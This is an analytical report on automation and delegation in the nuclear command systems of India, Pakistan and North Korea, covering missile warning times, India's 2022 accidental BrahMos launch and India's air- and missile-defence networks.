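# Automation pressures on the nuclear command systems of India, Pakistan and North Korea

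## Nuclear command, and the difference between delegating and automating it

India, Pakistan and North Korea are three of the nine states that possess nuclear weapons. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, in what it described as a peaceful test. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. Each has since had to decide who may order a nuclear strike, how the order reaches the people who hold the weapons, and what those people should do if the leader is dead or out of contact. Specialists call the people, procedures, sensors and communications links involved nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

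Machines have been part of NC3 for decades, and people have long worried about their role. Topychkanov (2020) recounts in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that in January 1988 an Indian minister told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command systems were in danger of "becoming increasingly automated". India now has its own nuclear command system. Like Pakistan and North Korea, it has a small arsenal, dangerous enemies and a thin sensor network, which give all three countries reasons to automate more of the work or to let more people order a launch.

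No public evidence shows that any of the three has given a launch decision to a machine. In *World nuclear forces*, their yearly count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) are confident that artificial intelligence now contributes to many of the world's NC3 systems. Every nuclear state keeps the details secret, so they can only assume that its main role is in support work such as predicting equipment failures, running training simulators and routine monitoring.

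### From sensor to missile

A nuclear response to an incoming missile takes several steps. The first is detection, when a satellite may see the heat of the missile's engine or a radar may pick it up as it climbs. The next is to assess whether the signal is a real missile or an equipment fault, whether it is a test or an attack, how many missiles there are, and where they will land. The leader then decides how to respond, with whichever advisers are within reach. The order has to carry proof that it came from the leader, usually a code, because a crew that obeyed unverified orders would endanger its own country. Radio, cable or satellite links transmit the order to a missile unit, an airbase or a submarine, and a crew fires. If the state keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, somebody must also attach them, and that work has to start much earlier.

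States have designed the authentication step in very different ways. In apartheid South Africa, which built six bombs and later scrapped them, the president would have sent simultaneous orders to two ministers. They would have passed codes down parallel chains that included the armed forces, the atomic energy corporation and the state arms company, so that none of these could act alone. In Cold War France, the president held a code that proved where an order came from, but crews could apparently fire without waiting for it. *The Fulcrum of Fragility* (Arceneaux and Feaver 2022), a survey of command in eight smaller nuclear powers, describes both systems. The French crews could use the weapons whether or not they were authorized to, and a good deal of confusion about nuclear command comes from treating ability and authority as the same thing.

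### Always and never

The central problem in nuclear command is that leaders want the weapons always to work when they order it and never to go off otherwise, but most measures that help with one goal hurt the other. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, calls this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians*, his 1992 book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons.

A leader who fears that an enemy strike will cut him off may let field commanders fire on their own judgement. This makes the weapons more likely to be usable after such a strike, but also more likely to go off by mistake or be fired on the order of a rogue officer. Putting them behind codes, committees and separate storage sites would stop the rogue officer, but it would also stop a loyal one who has lost radio contact.

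The permissive action link, a widely known safeguard, is a coded lock inside the weapon that allows only a few tries. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, points out that such locks delay an unauthorised user but do not stop him permanently. Narang describes the underlying choice as whether a force that loses contact with its leader does nothing (fails safe) or can still fire (fails deadly).

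Feaver's names for the two leanings are assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision and the custody of the weapons at the centre. Under delegative control, lower commanders hold usable weapons and have some freedom to decide. The labels suggest a fixed setting, though, and that is misleading. Somebody in uniform has to fire the weapon in the end, so for Narang "all states delegate" at some point, and what distinguishes them is when. (He means by this that they give up the ability to use the weapons, whoever has the authority.)

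Arceneaux and Feaver revise the scheme to classify states by when they hand over usable weapons. Control is delegative if the handover happens in peacetime, conditional if it happens early in a crisis, and assertive if it happens only late in a war. They class India as assertive, and Pakistan and North Korea as conditional. Narang agrees about Pakistan and North Korea but suspects that India may also delegate early.

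The risks of conditional control appear mainly in a crisis. Weapons come out of storage as tension rises, which an enemy may read as preparation for an attack. Officers gain influence over nuclear decisions when political leaders most need to restrain them. Crews who have seldom handled live nuclear weapons have to manage them while expecting to be bombed.

### Automation, delegation and automatic launch

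Commentary on AI and nuclear weapons often runs together three arrangements that leave very different amounts of room for human judgement.

The mildest form of automation is in warning and support. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America, uses a system named Pathfinder to merge data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) also describes older missile-warning software that uses fixed rules to identify a launch, calculate the trajectory and pass the result to human operators, who check it. People still make every decision, but they can still lose some of their ability to judge the evidence, because an officer with one merged picture and very little time cannot go back through 300 sensors. In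 2025 the American nuclear command promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. This broad promise does not specify how much time the human would have or what he or she could check the machine's output against.

Delegation keeps human judgement but moves it to another person. Each British prime minister, on taking office, writes a "letter of last resort", kept in a safe aboard every missile submarine, which tells the commander what to do if contact with the government is lost. This is an example of predelegation, in which a leader grants authority before a war, to take effect under stated conditions. The commander must still use judgement, above all in deciding, with very little information, whether radio silence means that the government no longer exists.

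In an automatic launch system, a machine fires when it detects that preset conditions are met, without a person making the decision. People exercise judgement only when they write the rule. The pure case is a fictional one, the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which responds to a nuclear attack by itself and which nobody can switch off.

Real arrangements can fall between these cases, and "automatic" can refer to several of them. Smith and Bernstein (2022), in *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control*, use "automaticity" for a system in which Kim Jong Un, fearing an imminent attack, would send out a pre-recorded order to fire at preplanned targets. The order is fixed in advance, but Kim still decides whether to send it, so this is not automatic launch in the sense used here. North Korea's nuclear law, passed a month after their study appeared, provides for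 an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers the command system, which could mean that a machine launches the strike or that officers follow a standing order. Automation can also serve the "never" side of the dilemma by stopping a launch. In China, according to two scholars whom Arceneaux and Feaver cite, a launch aborts automatically if any step breaks the verification rules.

### What the attacker aims at

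A counterforce attack targets the enemy's nuclear weapons, launchers and command sites, while a decapitation attack kills the leaders or cuts their links to the nuclear forces. The targets overlap, but a state that fears counterforce needs weapons that can survive the attack or be launched before it hits, whereas one that fears decapitation needs a person or machine other than the leader that can give the order. Fear of decapitation, rather than of counterforce, therefore leads to delegation and automatic launch, and a leader who distrusts his officers may prefer the latter.

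Launch on warning means firing after detecting an incoming attack and before it lands. It puts the whole weight on the sensors and on the people or software that interpret them, so it is here that automated warning matters most. Clary, in *Survivability in the New Era of Counterforce*, a chapter of the same 2022 volume as Arceneaux and Feaver's, lists it last among six likely responses to counterforce and counts it among the most dangerous. The other five are:

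- more warheads
- more storage sites
- higher readiness
- better concealment
- faster dispersal

He doubts that India and Pakistan could launch on warning. Missiles travel between them so quickly that detecting one by radar or by its engine plume may leave no time to decide on a launch or start one. He thinks launch on warning against the United States is conceivable but perhaps unwise, since an enemy can attack the warning sensors too, and the American and Soviet systems seem to have produced many false alarms. The short flight time between India and Pakistan makes a machine's speed attractive, but it may also leave too little time for that speed to help.

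### Small arsenals and near enemies

The United States and Russia own about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 that are on high alert. India, Pakistan and North Korea together have about 420, or roughly 4 per cent. A surprise attack that destroyed nine-tenths of a country's arsenal would leave North Korea with six warheads and Russia, which has a stockpile of about 4,400, with 440, more than the three smaller states own together today.

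| | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads, January 2026 (SIPRI estimate) | About 190 | About 170 | About 60 |
| Main adversaries | Pakistan, China | India | United States, South Korea |
| Declared policy on first use | No first use, with an exception for chemical or biological attack | No such pledge; keeps first use open against a conventional attack | 2022 law permits first use, including against an attack it judges imminent |
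| Who holds launch authority | Prime minister | National Command Authority, under the prime minister; in practice the military | Kim Jong Un |

The warhead figures are less certain than they appear. Kristensen and Korda estimate them from the missiles and aircraft they can observe and from how much plutonium and enriched uranium each state has probably made. North Korea may have had enough material for at least 90 warheads, and the figure of 60 is their guess at how many it has assembled. Their Indian total includes about 26 warheads that they think India may have made for missiles not yet in service.

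Feaver calls the pressure on such states time-urgency, the degree to which a state believes that its arsenal must be ready for rapid use. It should be worst for a state with a small arsenal, little strategic depth and a nuclear-armed enemy, because its leaders can expect to lose the weapons they do not fire. Poorer states also have to choose between more weapons and better control of them, whereas the superpowers built hardened, duplicated command networks with almost no limit on spending.

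Exposure to nuclear attack was a poor predictor of delegation in Arceneaux and Feaver's eight cases, though one would expect the most exposed states to delegate soonest. China and India have both faced nuclear-armed rivals for decades and kept assertive control. Fear of conventional defeat was a better predictor. Cold War France, Pakistan and North Korea all faced possible invasion or overthrow by stronger conventional forces, and all three chose delegative or conditional control. Domestic instability has the opposite effect, since a ruler who fears a coup wants the weapons close to him. Both pressures are strong in Pakistan and North Korea, and conditional control looks like a compromise between them.

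Eight cases is a small sample, and the method is somewhat circular. Narang concedes that scholars often infer a state's command arrangements from its nuclear strategy because they lack better evidence. Where they have done so, a match between strategy and command proves little. The result about conventional threats deserves more weight because it contradicted expectations formed during the Cold War.

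### What outsiders can know

Reliable data on new nuclear states were so scarce when Feaver first wrote about them, in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992), that he offered a framework for deducing what their command systems might look like. More information has come out since, chiefly from official statements and interviews in India and Pakistan, but he and Arceneaux still ask readers to accept lower confidence than they would in other fields. Smith and Bernstein spent 18 months on North Korea, interviewed more than 20 specialists and called the evidence "murky at best". States have good reason to keep their command systems secret, because an enemy who had mapped one might disable the whole force without hitting a single missile.

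Published research on these systems is often written by people who are not neutral. Topychkanov observes that Indian and Pakistani researchers generally avoid writing about the risk of nuclear use or accident in their own countries because others may accuse them of exposing weaknesses. Rivals and other foreigners therefore do much of the work on each country's dangers. Foreign researchers have interests too. Smith and Bernstein worked at American military institutions, and part of their study considers how the United States and South Korea might exploit weak points in North Korean command.

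Official claims need the most care, since governments make them partly for the enemy to hear. During the Kashmir crisis of 1990, Pakistan took steps to suggest that it might be dispersing nuclear weapons, to deter an Indian attack, according to a later account by its army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg. Other senior Pakistanis, including the foreign minister at the time, dispute parts of his account. According to *How Much Is Enough?*, another chapter of the 2022 volume, Pakistan's weapons scientists were then far from sure that their devices would work if Pakistan tried to deliver them.

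## How much time a missile attack leaves for a decision

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a minute or two, then coasts like a thrown stone to its target. Because it coasts for most of the flight, school physics gives a fair estimate of how long a country under attack has to react.

### Flight times

Suppose a missile leaves the ground at speed v and angle γ, over a flat Earth with no air. Gravity needs v sin γ / g seconds to stop the climb, and the fall takes as long again, so the flight lasts T = 2v sin γ / g. In that time the missile covers a distance R = v² sin 2γ / g. It can reach a given distance with the least speed at 45 degrees, where R = v²/g. Substituting for v gives:

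T = √(2R/g)

A missile's flight time varies roughly with the square root of the distance, so it shrinks proportionally less than the distance does. The path from Sargodha, a Pakistani air base, to New Delhi is about 7 per cent as long as a typical path between the United States and the Soviet Union, but a missile takes about a quarter of the time to fly it.

In *Early Warning in South Asia*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated missile flight times between India and Pakistan. Their short-range formula is the same as the one used here, written in different notation, so the matching results don't independently confirm the arithmetic. They then add one minute for the engine burn and another for the fall through the atmosphere.

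| Route | Distance | √(2R/g) | Total flight, Mian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range battlefield missile | 60 km | 1.8 min | – |
| Pyongyang to Seoul | 195 km | 3.3 min | – |
| Sargodha to New Delhi | 581 km | 5.7 min | 8 min |
| Islamabad to New Delhi | 690 km | 6.3 min | – |
| Agra to Karachi | 1,128 km | 8.0 min | 10 min |
| Near Karachi to Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 km | 10.6 min | 13 min |

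The formula leaves out the engine burn, air resistance and the curve of the Earth. Curvature hardly matters at 600 km, but at 2,000 km the exact equation gives 701 seconds of coasting, while the short-range version gives 645. The 60 km figure is the least accurate because a missile on a 45-degree path peaks at a quarter of its range, here 15 km, so it never leaves the thicker air and spends much of its flight under power. Estimates for particular missiles are similar. Lewis (2019), in *Night of Murder*, gives about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen fired at New Delhi and under six for India's Pralay fired at Islamabad.

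An attacker can also choose a different launch angle. The flight time over a distance R is √(2R tan γ / g), where γ is the launch angle, so a launch at 30 degrees, called a depressed trajectory, takes 24 per cent less time than one at 45 and needs only 7 per cent more speed. A lofted trajectory, at 60 degrees, needs the same extra speed but takes 32 per cent longer. A missile built for long distances has more speed than it needs to reach a near target, so it can fly a depressed trajectory. Mian and colleagues simulated firing a missile with a range of about 1,080 km at a target 611 km away. It arrived in 312 seconds and never rose above 54 km. The shortest realistic warning for Delhi or Lahore is therefore about five minutes from launch.

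### When the radar sees it

The defender has less time than the missile's full flight, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. The radar also has to ignore the lowest few degrees of sky, where hills and buildings return too many echoes. Mian and colleagues calculated when an Israeli-made Green Pine radar, a type India had bought, would detect a missile if placed at Ambala in northern India, 437 km from Sargodha. A missile on the depressed path to New Delhi would come into view 87 seconds after launch, at a height of 30.5 km.

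Satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust would give at most a minute more warning than radar on this route, whereas American and Soviet satellites gave several minutes more. Such satellites cannot see through cloud, so they detect a missile reliably only 30 to 60 seconds after launch.

Low-flying cruise missiles are even harder to detect in time. The radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres and the constant accounts for the bending of radar waves in air. A radar on a 20-metre mast cannot detect a missile flying at 50 metres until it is about 48 km away. At Mach 2.8, or about 950 metres a second near the ground, the missile covers that distance in 50 seconds. A subsonic missile would take about three minutes. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 420 km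 away, if the aircraft was in the air and its radar was pointed the right way.

### What remains for people

A single radar detection is not enough for a warning, especially when a neighbour often tests missiles. The radar must track the object long enough to show that it is heading for a target inside the country, and Mian and colleagues allow 20 seconds for this. By then about 110 seconds have passed and about 200 remain. For comparison, they use a timeline that the American analyst Bruce Blair reconstructed from interviews with former NORAD officers. In it, issuing a launch order takes two minutes and firing Minuteman missiles from their silos takes three. The table below applies those American times to the five-minute flight.

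| Step | Time used | Time left from 312 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Missile climbs into the radar's view | 87 s | 225 s |
| Radar confirms the track | 20 s | 205 s |
| Order goes out | 120 s | 85 s |
| Missiles fire | 180 s | none, 95 s too late |

This budget does not yet include time to assess the warning, find the prime minister or discuss a response. Blair's timeline gives NORAD three minutes for assessment and the president about ten for deliberation. The same subtractions leave a little over a minute for all these steps on the ordinary eight-minute path, and about six minutes on the 13-minute path, if a radar is placed where it can detect the launch early. The American launch times also assume that the warheads are already on the missiles.

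The 20 seconds for confirmation look optimistic compared with the American record. From 1977 to 1984 the American warning system produced an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year, and about 5 per cent needed further analysis, or about one every three days. In a 1980 false alarm, NORAD had three minutes to reach a judgement but took eight, longer than the whole flight from Sargodha on a depressed path. Flocks of birds, unusual atmospheric conditions and sunlight glinting off clouds have all caused false readings. Faster software could shorten the assessment, but lowering the threshold for declaring a missile would also produce more false alarms, and no software can shorten the 87 seconds before the missile comes into view.

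Mian and colleagues conclude that in the worst case there is just enough time to tell the leaders that an attack is under way, and none to consult or deliberate. Lewis thinks even a warning is extremely unlikely to reach either prime minister before the missile does. The arithmetic supports both conclusions for the capitals, but India's southern cities would have more time because they are much farther from Pakistan.

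War could leave Pakistan even less time to decide. Ganguly and Warren (2025) expect India to attack Pakistan's air defences early in a future conflict, because it learned in 2025 what those defences can do. They warn that such attacks may weaken Pakistan's nuclear early warning.

### The accidental launch of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile developed with Russia, into Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight. Pakistan's air force said it detected the missile at 18:43:43 local time near Sirsa, 104 km inside India. The missile flew south-west, turned north-west, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near Mian Channu at 18:50:29. Pakistan thus had 6 minutes and 46 seconds between detection and impact, and just over three minutes before the missile entered its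 airspace.

The missile was easy for radar to detect because it was flying high. According to a Pakistani briefing reported by Dawn (2022), it was at 40,000 feet when the air force found it. For a radar on a 20-metre mast, a missile at that height comes over the horizon about 470 km away, ten times as far as a missile at 50 metres.

India and Pakistan disagree about where the missile was launched. Pakistani officers said they tracked it from its launch near Sirsa, and *The missile incident and Indian misinformation* (2022), from the Pakistani think tank CASS, repeats that the air force tracked it continuously from launch. Indian officials said it took off near Ambala, about 175 km from Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists considers this more likely, because a BrahMos base is known to exist near Ambala and none is known near Sirsa. If so, the missile had been flying for at least three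 minutes before Pakistan detected it. Pakistani officials also inferred that it was heading for a firing range in Rajasthan before it swerved, while Indian defence sources said it was following the path it would have taken in a war. Pakistan's published speeds are also inconsistent. Travelling 124 km in 3 minutes and 44 seconds requires an average speed of about 550 metres a second, well below the Mach 2.5 to 3 that the officers claimed, though the missile may have slowed as it came down.

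Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down. Its officers explained that peacetime measures differ from those in place during a war or a period of escalation. Indian press reports say Pakistan then grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and kept frontline bases and strike aircraft on alert until 14 March. According to Pakistani officials, India never used the military hotline to tell them what had happened, and it made no public statement for two days.

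India changed its explanation of the accidental launch. On 11 March its defence ministry blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, in a statement quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August the air force blamed departures from standard procedure. It dismissed three officers, according to Kadidal's *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch* (2022). It later told the Delhi High Court that the crew knew the missile's combat connectors were still attached to a junction box and failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing. Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, one of the dismissed officers, disputes the case against him, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). Indian defence sources had said that a launch required someone to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter codes,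 which fits human error better than a spontaneous fault. India also had a commercial reason to prefer human error as the explanation, because it had just sold the BrahMos to the Philippines for $375 million. Pakistan rejected what it called India's "purported closure" of the matter and asked for a joint investigation, according to Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*.

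Choices made before the launch did much to keep the accident small. The missile carried no warhead, Pakistan's peacetime rules did not call for an immediate counter-attack, and India may not have loaded a real target. It was also lucky that nobody died. In 2023 a lawyer for the Indian government told the court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation*. The same track during a crisis, with wartime rules in force and a missile that Pakistan took to be nuclear, would have been a much harder test. (There is no public evidence that the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead, though Indian media often describe it as able to.)

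### Launching on warning or riding out the attack

If leaders have three minutes and need ten, their state can still ride out the attack and decide afterwards what to do, so it does not have to leave the decision to a machine or a standing order. Mian and colleagues write that any response "would have to be predetermined and automatic", but they do not mean only a launch by machine, since riding out the attack is one of the two responses they describe.

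The argument for automation therefore also depends on the premise that the state must respond before the missiles land. A state needs to do so only if it expects the attack to destroy its ability to retaliate. If enough of its weapons would survive, along with somebody able to order their use, its leaders can wait for the explosions, find out what happened and take hours to decide how to respond. Waiting also removes the danger of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, because no missiles would land.

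In *When early warning is no warning*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) argued that India and Pakistan should agree not to build early-warning systems at all. They argued that a warning too short to inform a real decision mainly creates a temptation to launch on it, and they thought that military organisations with such a system would drift towards doing so. Their proposal goes too far, because even a short warning can send people to shelter or cue missile defences. The case for automating interceptors is strong because they are useless unless they fire before the incoming missile lands. In 2003 the same physicists thought that non-nuclear interceptors could fire without a human decision, but a year later they warned that the other side might mistake an interceptor for a nuclear attack.

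The chief executive of Digantara, an Indian company working on detecting missiles from space, argues the opposite in The Week's *Seconds matter* (2026), saying that earlier detection encourages restraint. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but a second, independent sensor could expose some false alarms. For a missile flying between Sargodha and New Delhi, however, it could add at most a minute of warning. Afzal (2026), in *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia*, worries that AI will shorten the time for deliberation, and proposes "decision buffers" to slow down action in a crisis. She offers little direct evidence that AI has already shortened deliberation in nuclear command. In a ballistic missile attack, a state can use a buffer only if it has already decided that it can wait.

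Riding out an attack is hard for a state with a small arsenal, because it has to survive strikes on both its weapons and its leaders. Lewis thinks India in particular might feel compelled to strike while Pakistan's missiles are still in their garrisons, or to kill Pakistan's leaders before they can order the missiles to disperse. A Pakistani government that feared this would have to move its launchers early in a crisis, days or hours before any radar detected a missile, and decide then how much authority to delegate to their crews.

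## India's early warning and missile defence, and what they hand to machines

The clearest public evidence of automation near India's nuclear command comes from the country's air and missile defences. India began a ballistic missile defence programme in 1999–2000. Its air-defence networks now leave much of the tracking, sorting and weapon selection to computers. None of these systems launches nuclear weapons, but the leaders who would have to order a launch would probably learn of an attack from the radars these systems use.

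### Radars, aircraft and a gap in space

India deployed its Green Pine radars in 2002 and 2005. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the state weapons developer, then built longer-range radars based on the design. The table below takes their ranges from *Mission Sudarshan Chakra* (Chinoy and Minhas, 2026), a collection of essays, many by retired officers, from a New Delhi think tank that the defence ministry funds. The last column applies the previous section's horizon formula to each range.

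| Radar | Year | Stated range | Lowest height visible at that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swordfish | 2009 | Over 600 km | About 21 km |
| Swordfish upgrade (LRTR-2) | – | 1,500 km | About 130 km |
| Very long-range tracking radar | 2017 | Over 3,000 km | About 530 km |

The true heights are somewhat greater, because thin air bends radar waves less. The 3,000 km range makes little difference against Pakistan, because a missile flying from Sargodha to New Delhi at the ordinary angle peaks at about 145 km. The largest radars are more useful against Chinese missiles and for watching objects in space. India has approved two more of them under an agreement between the air force and the National Technical Research Organisation, a technical intelligence agency.

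India has two types of radar aircraft for detecting low-flying missiles: the Phalcon, which carries an Israeli radar, and the smaller, Indian-developed Netra. It plans to buy six improved Netras. Air Marshal R. G. K. Kapoor, a retired head of India's Central Air Command, writes in Chinoy and Minhas's book that the country needs more such aircraft to watch its borders round the clock. The navy's missile-tracking ship INS Dhruv, commissioned in 2021, can carry radars out to sea, but one ship cannot keep a permanent watch.

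India's early warning is weakest in space. Kapoor calls its space-based capability "currently negligible" and wants launch-detection satellites between 2027 and 2030. India has imaging satellites, and South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center in Washington, reports a plan to add 52 satellites in five years. But a satellite that photographs a missile base as it passes overhead can't provide launch warning. That requires infrared sensors that watch the same ground continuously, either from a very high orbit or from many satellites in low orbits. Until India has such sensors, its first sign of a ballistic missile will probably be a radar track.

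### Interceptors

India designed its missile defence in two phases, each with one interceptor for high altitudes and one for lower ones. Phase I is meant to stop missiles with ranges of up to about 2,000 km, which include most of Pakistan's missiles. Its upper interceptor, the Prithvi Air Defence missile, first flew in 2006 and can reach an altitude of 80 km. A replacement that can reach 150 km destroyed a target at an altitude of 100 km in 2017. The lower interceptor, the Advanced Air Defence missile, works below 30 km.

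Phase II is meant to intercept missiles with ranges of up to 5,000 km. Its AD-1 interceptor works inside the atmosphere and just above it, and the AD-2 works higher up. The AD-1 first flew on 2 November 2022, according to Kajal and Udoshi's *India test-flies indigenous AD-1 missile*, published by the defence publisher Janes. A second Phase II test followed in July 2024. The defence ministry identified that missile as an AD-1 too, according to Grevatt's *India advances Phase II BMD interceptor*. But *BMD Phase 2 Interceptors*, an analyst's blog post (thumkar, 2026), labels a photograph of the test as the AD-2.

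Reports of the latest tests, on 10 and 11 June 2026, are also inconsistent. The Tribune's *India successfully tests multi-layered air defence against ballistic missiles* reported three interceptor trials. The announcement as printed in FORCE's *DRDO Demonstrates the Nation's Next Gen Defence Capabilities* mentions three flights, including the first test of a naval anti-ship missile, and government sources told News Arena India (2026) that there were two interceptors. The tests therefore most likely involved two interceptors and one anti-ship missile. The announcement also claimed an ability to engage missiles "up to" intercontinental range, which is exaggerated, since intercontinental missiles have ranges above 5,500 km.

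India describes all these tests as successes, but they are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a war. On a test range, the crew normally knows the day, the direction and the type of missile, and faces only one or two targets. It is also unclear whether India has deployed even Phase I. Indian Defence News' *Inside Mission Sudarshan Chakra* (2026), citing the Times of India, writes that the programme has "reportedly" validated Phase I for protecting key cities. Indian Masterminds, a less reliable news site, reports that deployment around Delhi still awaits approval.

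India's Russian-made S-400 air-defence system is in service and can hit aircraft up to 400 km away and some ballistic missiles at shorter distances. India ordered five squadrons in 2018 for about $5.4 billion. Russia delivered the fourth in June 2026, and India expects the fifth in early 2027. India has also approved five more. Indian Defence News notes that stopping missiles with several warheads, or with warheads that manoeuvre, would require other defences.

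### IACCS and Akashteer

The air force's network, the Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS), has control centres called nodes that collect tracks from military and civilian radars and merge them into a single picture. The nodes then identify each object, assess the threat it poses and assign it to a fighter, missile battery or gun. Group Captain Sukhbir Kaur Minhas, an editor of *Mission Sudarshan Chakra*, writes that the first phase provided for five nodes by 2015 and that the air force has been adding more. The army's equivalent, Akashteer, controls its air-defence guns and short-range missiles and exchanges data with IACCS. The navy's network is called Trigun.

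Any sensor in such a network can guide any weapon, so a battery can fire at a missile its own radar has not yet found. A node can also keep operating if an enemy destroys one of its radars.

It is unclear how far the missile-defence radars are part of this network. Minhas writes that IACCS coordinates both the warning and the response of the ballistic missile defence. In another chapter of the same book, Air Marshal V. P. S. Rana writes that India can connect the two systems but has yet to use this capability properly. Both are air-defence specialists, so their disagreement may mean that the systems are only partly connected.

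### Mission Sudarshan Chakra at the end of 2026

On 15 August 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a national shield to protect India's important military and civilian sites by 2035. He named it Mission Sudarshan Chakra, after the Hindu god Krishna's discus, and promised it would also "hit back at the enemy many times more". Modi wanted Indians to design and make all of it. The defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, has since said that work has begun and that the shield will include some imports, according to The Mainstream's *India accelerates work on new air defence and counter drone mission* (2026).

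At the end of 2026, the mission consists mostly of existing equipment and plans to connect it. The armed forces published a joint air-defence doctrine in May. In July, DRDO made the first test flight of Kusha, an Indian counterpart to the S-400, against what Indian Defence News calls a simulated target. Kusha should enter service between 2028 and 2030. In June, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh spoke of three layers of protection and a "decisive punch", according to Brahmand, an Indian defence news site.

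No detailed design is public, and Indian experts disagree about what it should be. Lieutenant General Balraj Singh Nagal, another contributor to Chinoy and Minhas's book, wants coverage out to 7,000 km, which would include all of China. Kapoor proposes 2,000 to 2,500 km beyond the border and doubts that the shield will work fully against hypersonic weapons by 2035. India Foundation (2026), a New Delhi think tank, lists "AI-enabled decision-making" among the mission's components but doesn't say which decisions.

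### One engagement, step by step

Kapoor writes that every step, from detection through identification, tracking and weapon assignment to assessment of the result, "must be automatically controlled". Yet he also describes the computer offering options to a human commander. He lists among the mission's open questions where to place people "in the loop", with the machine waiting for their approval, and where to place them "on the loop", with the machine acting unless somebody stops it.

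| Step | What the machine does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks a radar echo out of the noise | Set the threshold beforehand |
| Track formation | Joins echoes from several radars into one path | Discard a doubtful track |
| Classification | Matches speed, height and path to known types | Challenge the label, given time and the raw data |
| Impact prediction | Projects the path to the ground | Very little |
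| Weapon assignment | Chooses a battery and interceptor | Change the choice |
| Firing | Calculates the moment of launch | Approve or veto |
| Kill assessment | Checks whether the target is still coming | Almost nothing, if a second shot is to follow |

On the depressed path from the previous section, a missile lands 312 seconds after launch, and the radar has a confirmed track with 205 seconds left. The missile peaks at 54 km, far below the height of the 2017 interception, so the lower interceptor may have to stop it. The missile takes about 70 seconds to fall from its peak to 30 km, where the interceptor can first reach it, and about 35 more to hit the ground. An interceptor averaging one kilometre a second needs 30 seconds to climb to 30 km, so to meet the missile there it must launch about 65 seconds before the missile lands. This leaves about 140 seconds for every step between the confirmed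 track and the interceptor's launch.

A trained officer can use a veto in 140 seconds, though he cannot calculate the track by hand. A second shot allows much less time. If the first interceptor misses at 30 km and the battery tries again at 15 km, the missile covers that distance in 19 seconds, and the second interceptor needs 15 of them to climb. That leaves four seconds to recognise the miss and fire, so a person must either approve the second shot in advance or fire two interceptors at the start. A ground radar detects the low, supersonic cruise missile of the previous section about 50 seconds before it arrives, which may leave half a minute for the whole sequence. Slow drones allow minutes each, but a hundred of them would overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

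Impact prediction lets a battery save interceptors by ignoring missiles that will land on uninhabited land, as Israel's Iron Dome does. The computer multiplies the missile's horizontal speed by the time left before it reaches the ground, so with 200 seconds left, an error of 10 metres a second moves the predicted impact point by 2 km. Errors in vertical speed can move it farther. Early in the flight, the prediction can show whether a missile is heading for Delhi or farmland, but it may not show whether the target is a command bunker or an ordinary barracks, and it cannot show whether the warhead is nuclear.

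### What the networks did in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and Indian officials credit the IACCS and Akashteer networks with stopping Pakistan's missiles and drones. Modi said in his August speech that Pakistan's weapons "could not cause even the slightest damage". General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, said Akashteer helped neutralise missile and drone threats, according to Outlook India's *Mission Sudarshan Chakra Will Be India's 'Iron Dome', Says CDS Chauhan*. Nagal calls the two networks a barrier that Pakistan's missiles failed to penetrate for nearly 100 hours. The Times of India report makes a narrower claim, that IACCS connected sensors and weapons so that different systems could coordinate their fire.

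Other Indian accounts contradict Modi's claim. *Mission Sudarshan Chakra*, in the Indian technology magazine Electronics For You, reports that some drones got through and struck civilian areas near the border, and that poor coordination between radar networks prevented consistent integration. The introduction to Chinoy and Minhas's book, which is friendly to the programme, also lists gaps in low-level radar, electronic warfare and defence against drones.

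None of these accounts reports how many shots a machine chose, or whether any weapon fired without a person's approval. South Asian Voices writes that India claimed to have used a "fully AI powered autonomous defense system", meaning Akashteer. Nagal describes an automated control and reporting system, which could mean only that computers passed on the tracks and recommended the weapons. The evidence supports the claim that the networks helped people shoot down many drones and missiles, but it does not establish that India let machines run the battle.

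### From air defence to nuclear command

An automated air-defence network can influence a nuclear decision even if it is not connected to any nuclear weapon. IACCS distributes a common picture to the field, to regional commands and to air headquarters and above, so a software error at the lowest level can appear at every level at once. If officers at different levels agree about a track because they are all looking at the same data, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Public sources do not describe how a missile warning travels from this picture to the prime minister, or whether it includes any indication of how uncertain it is.

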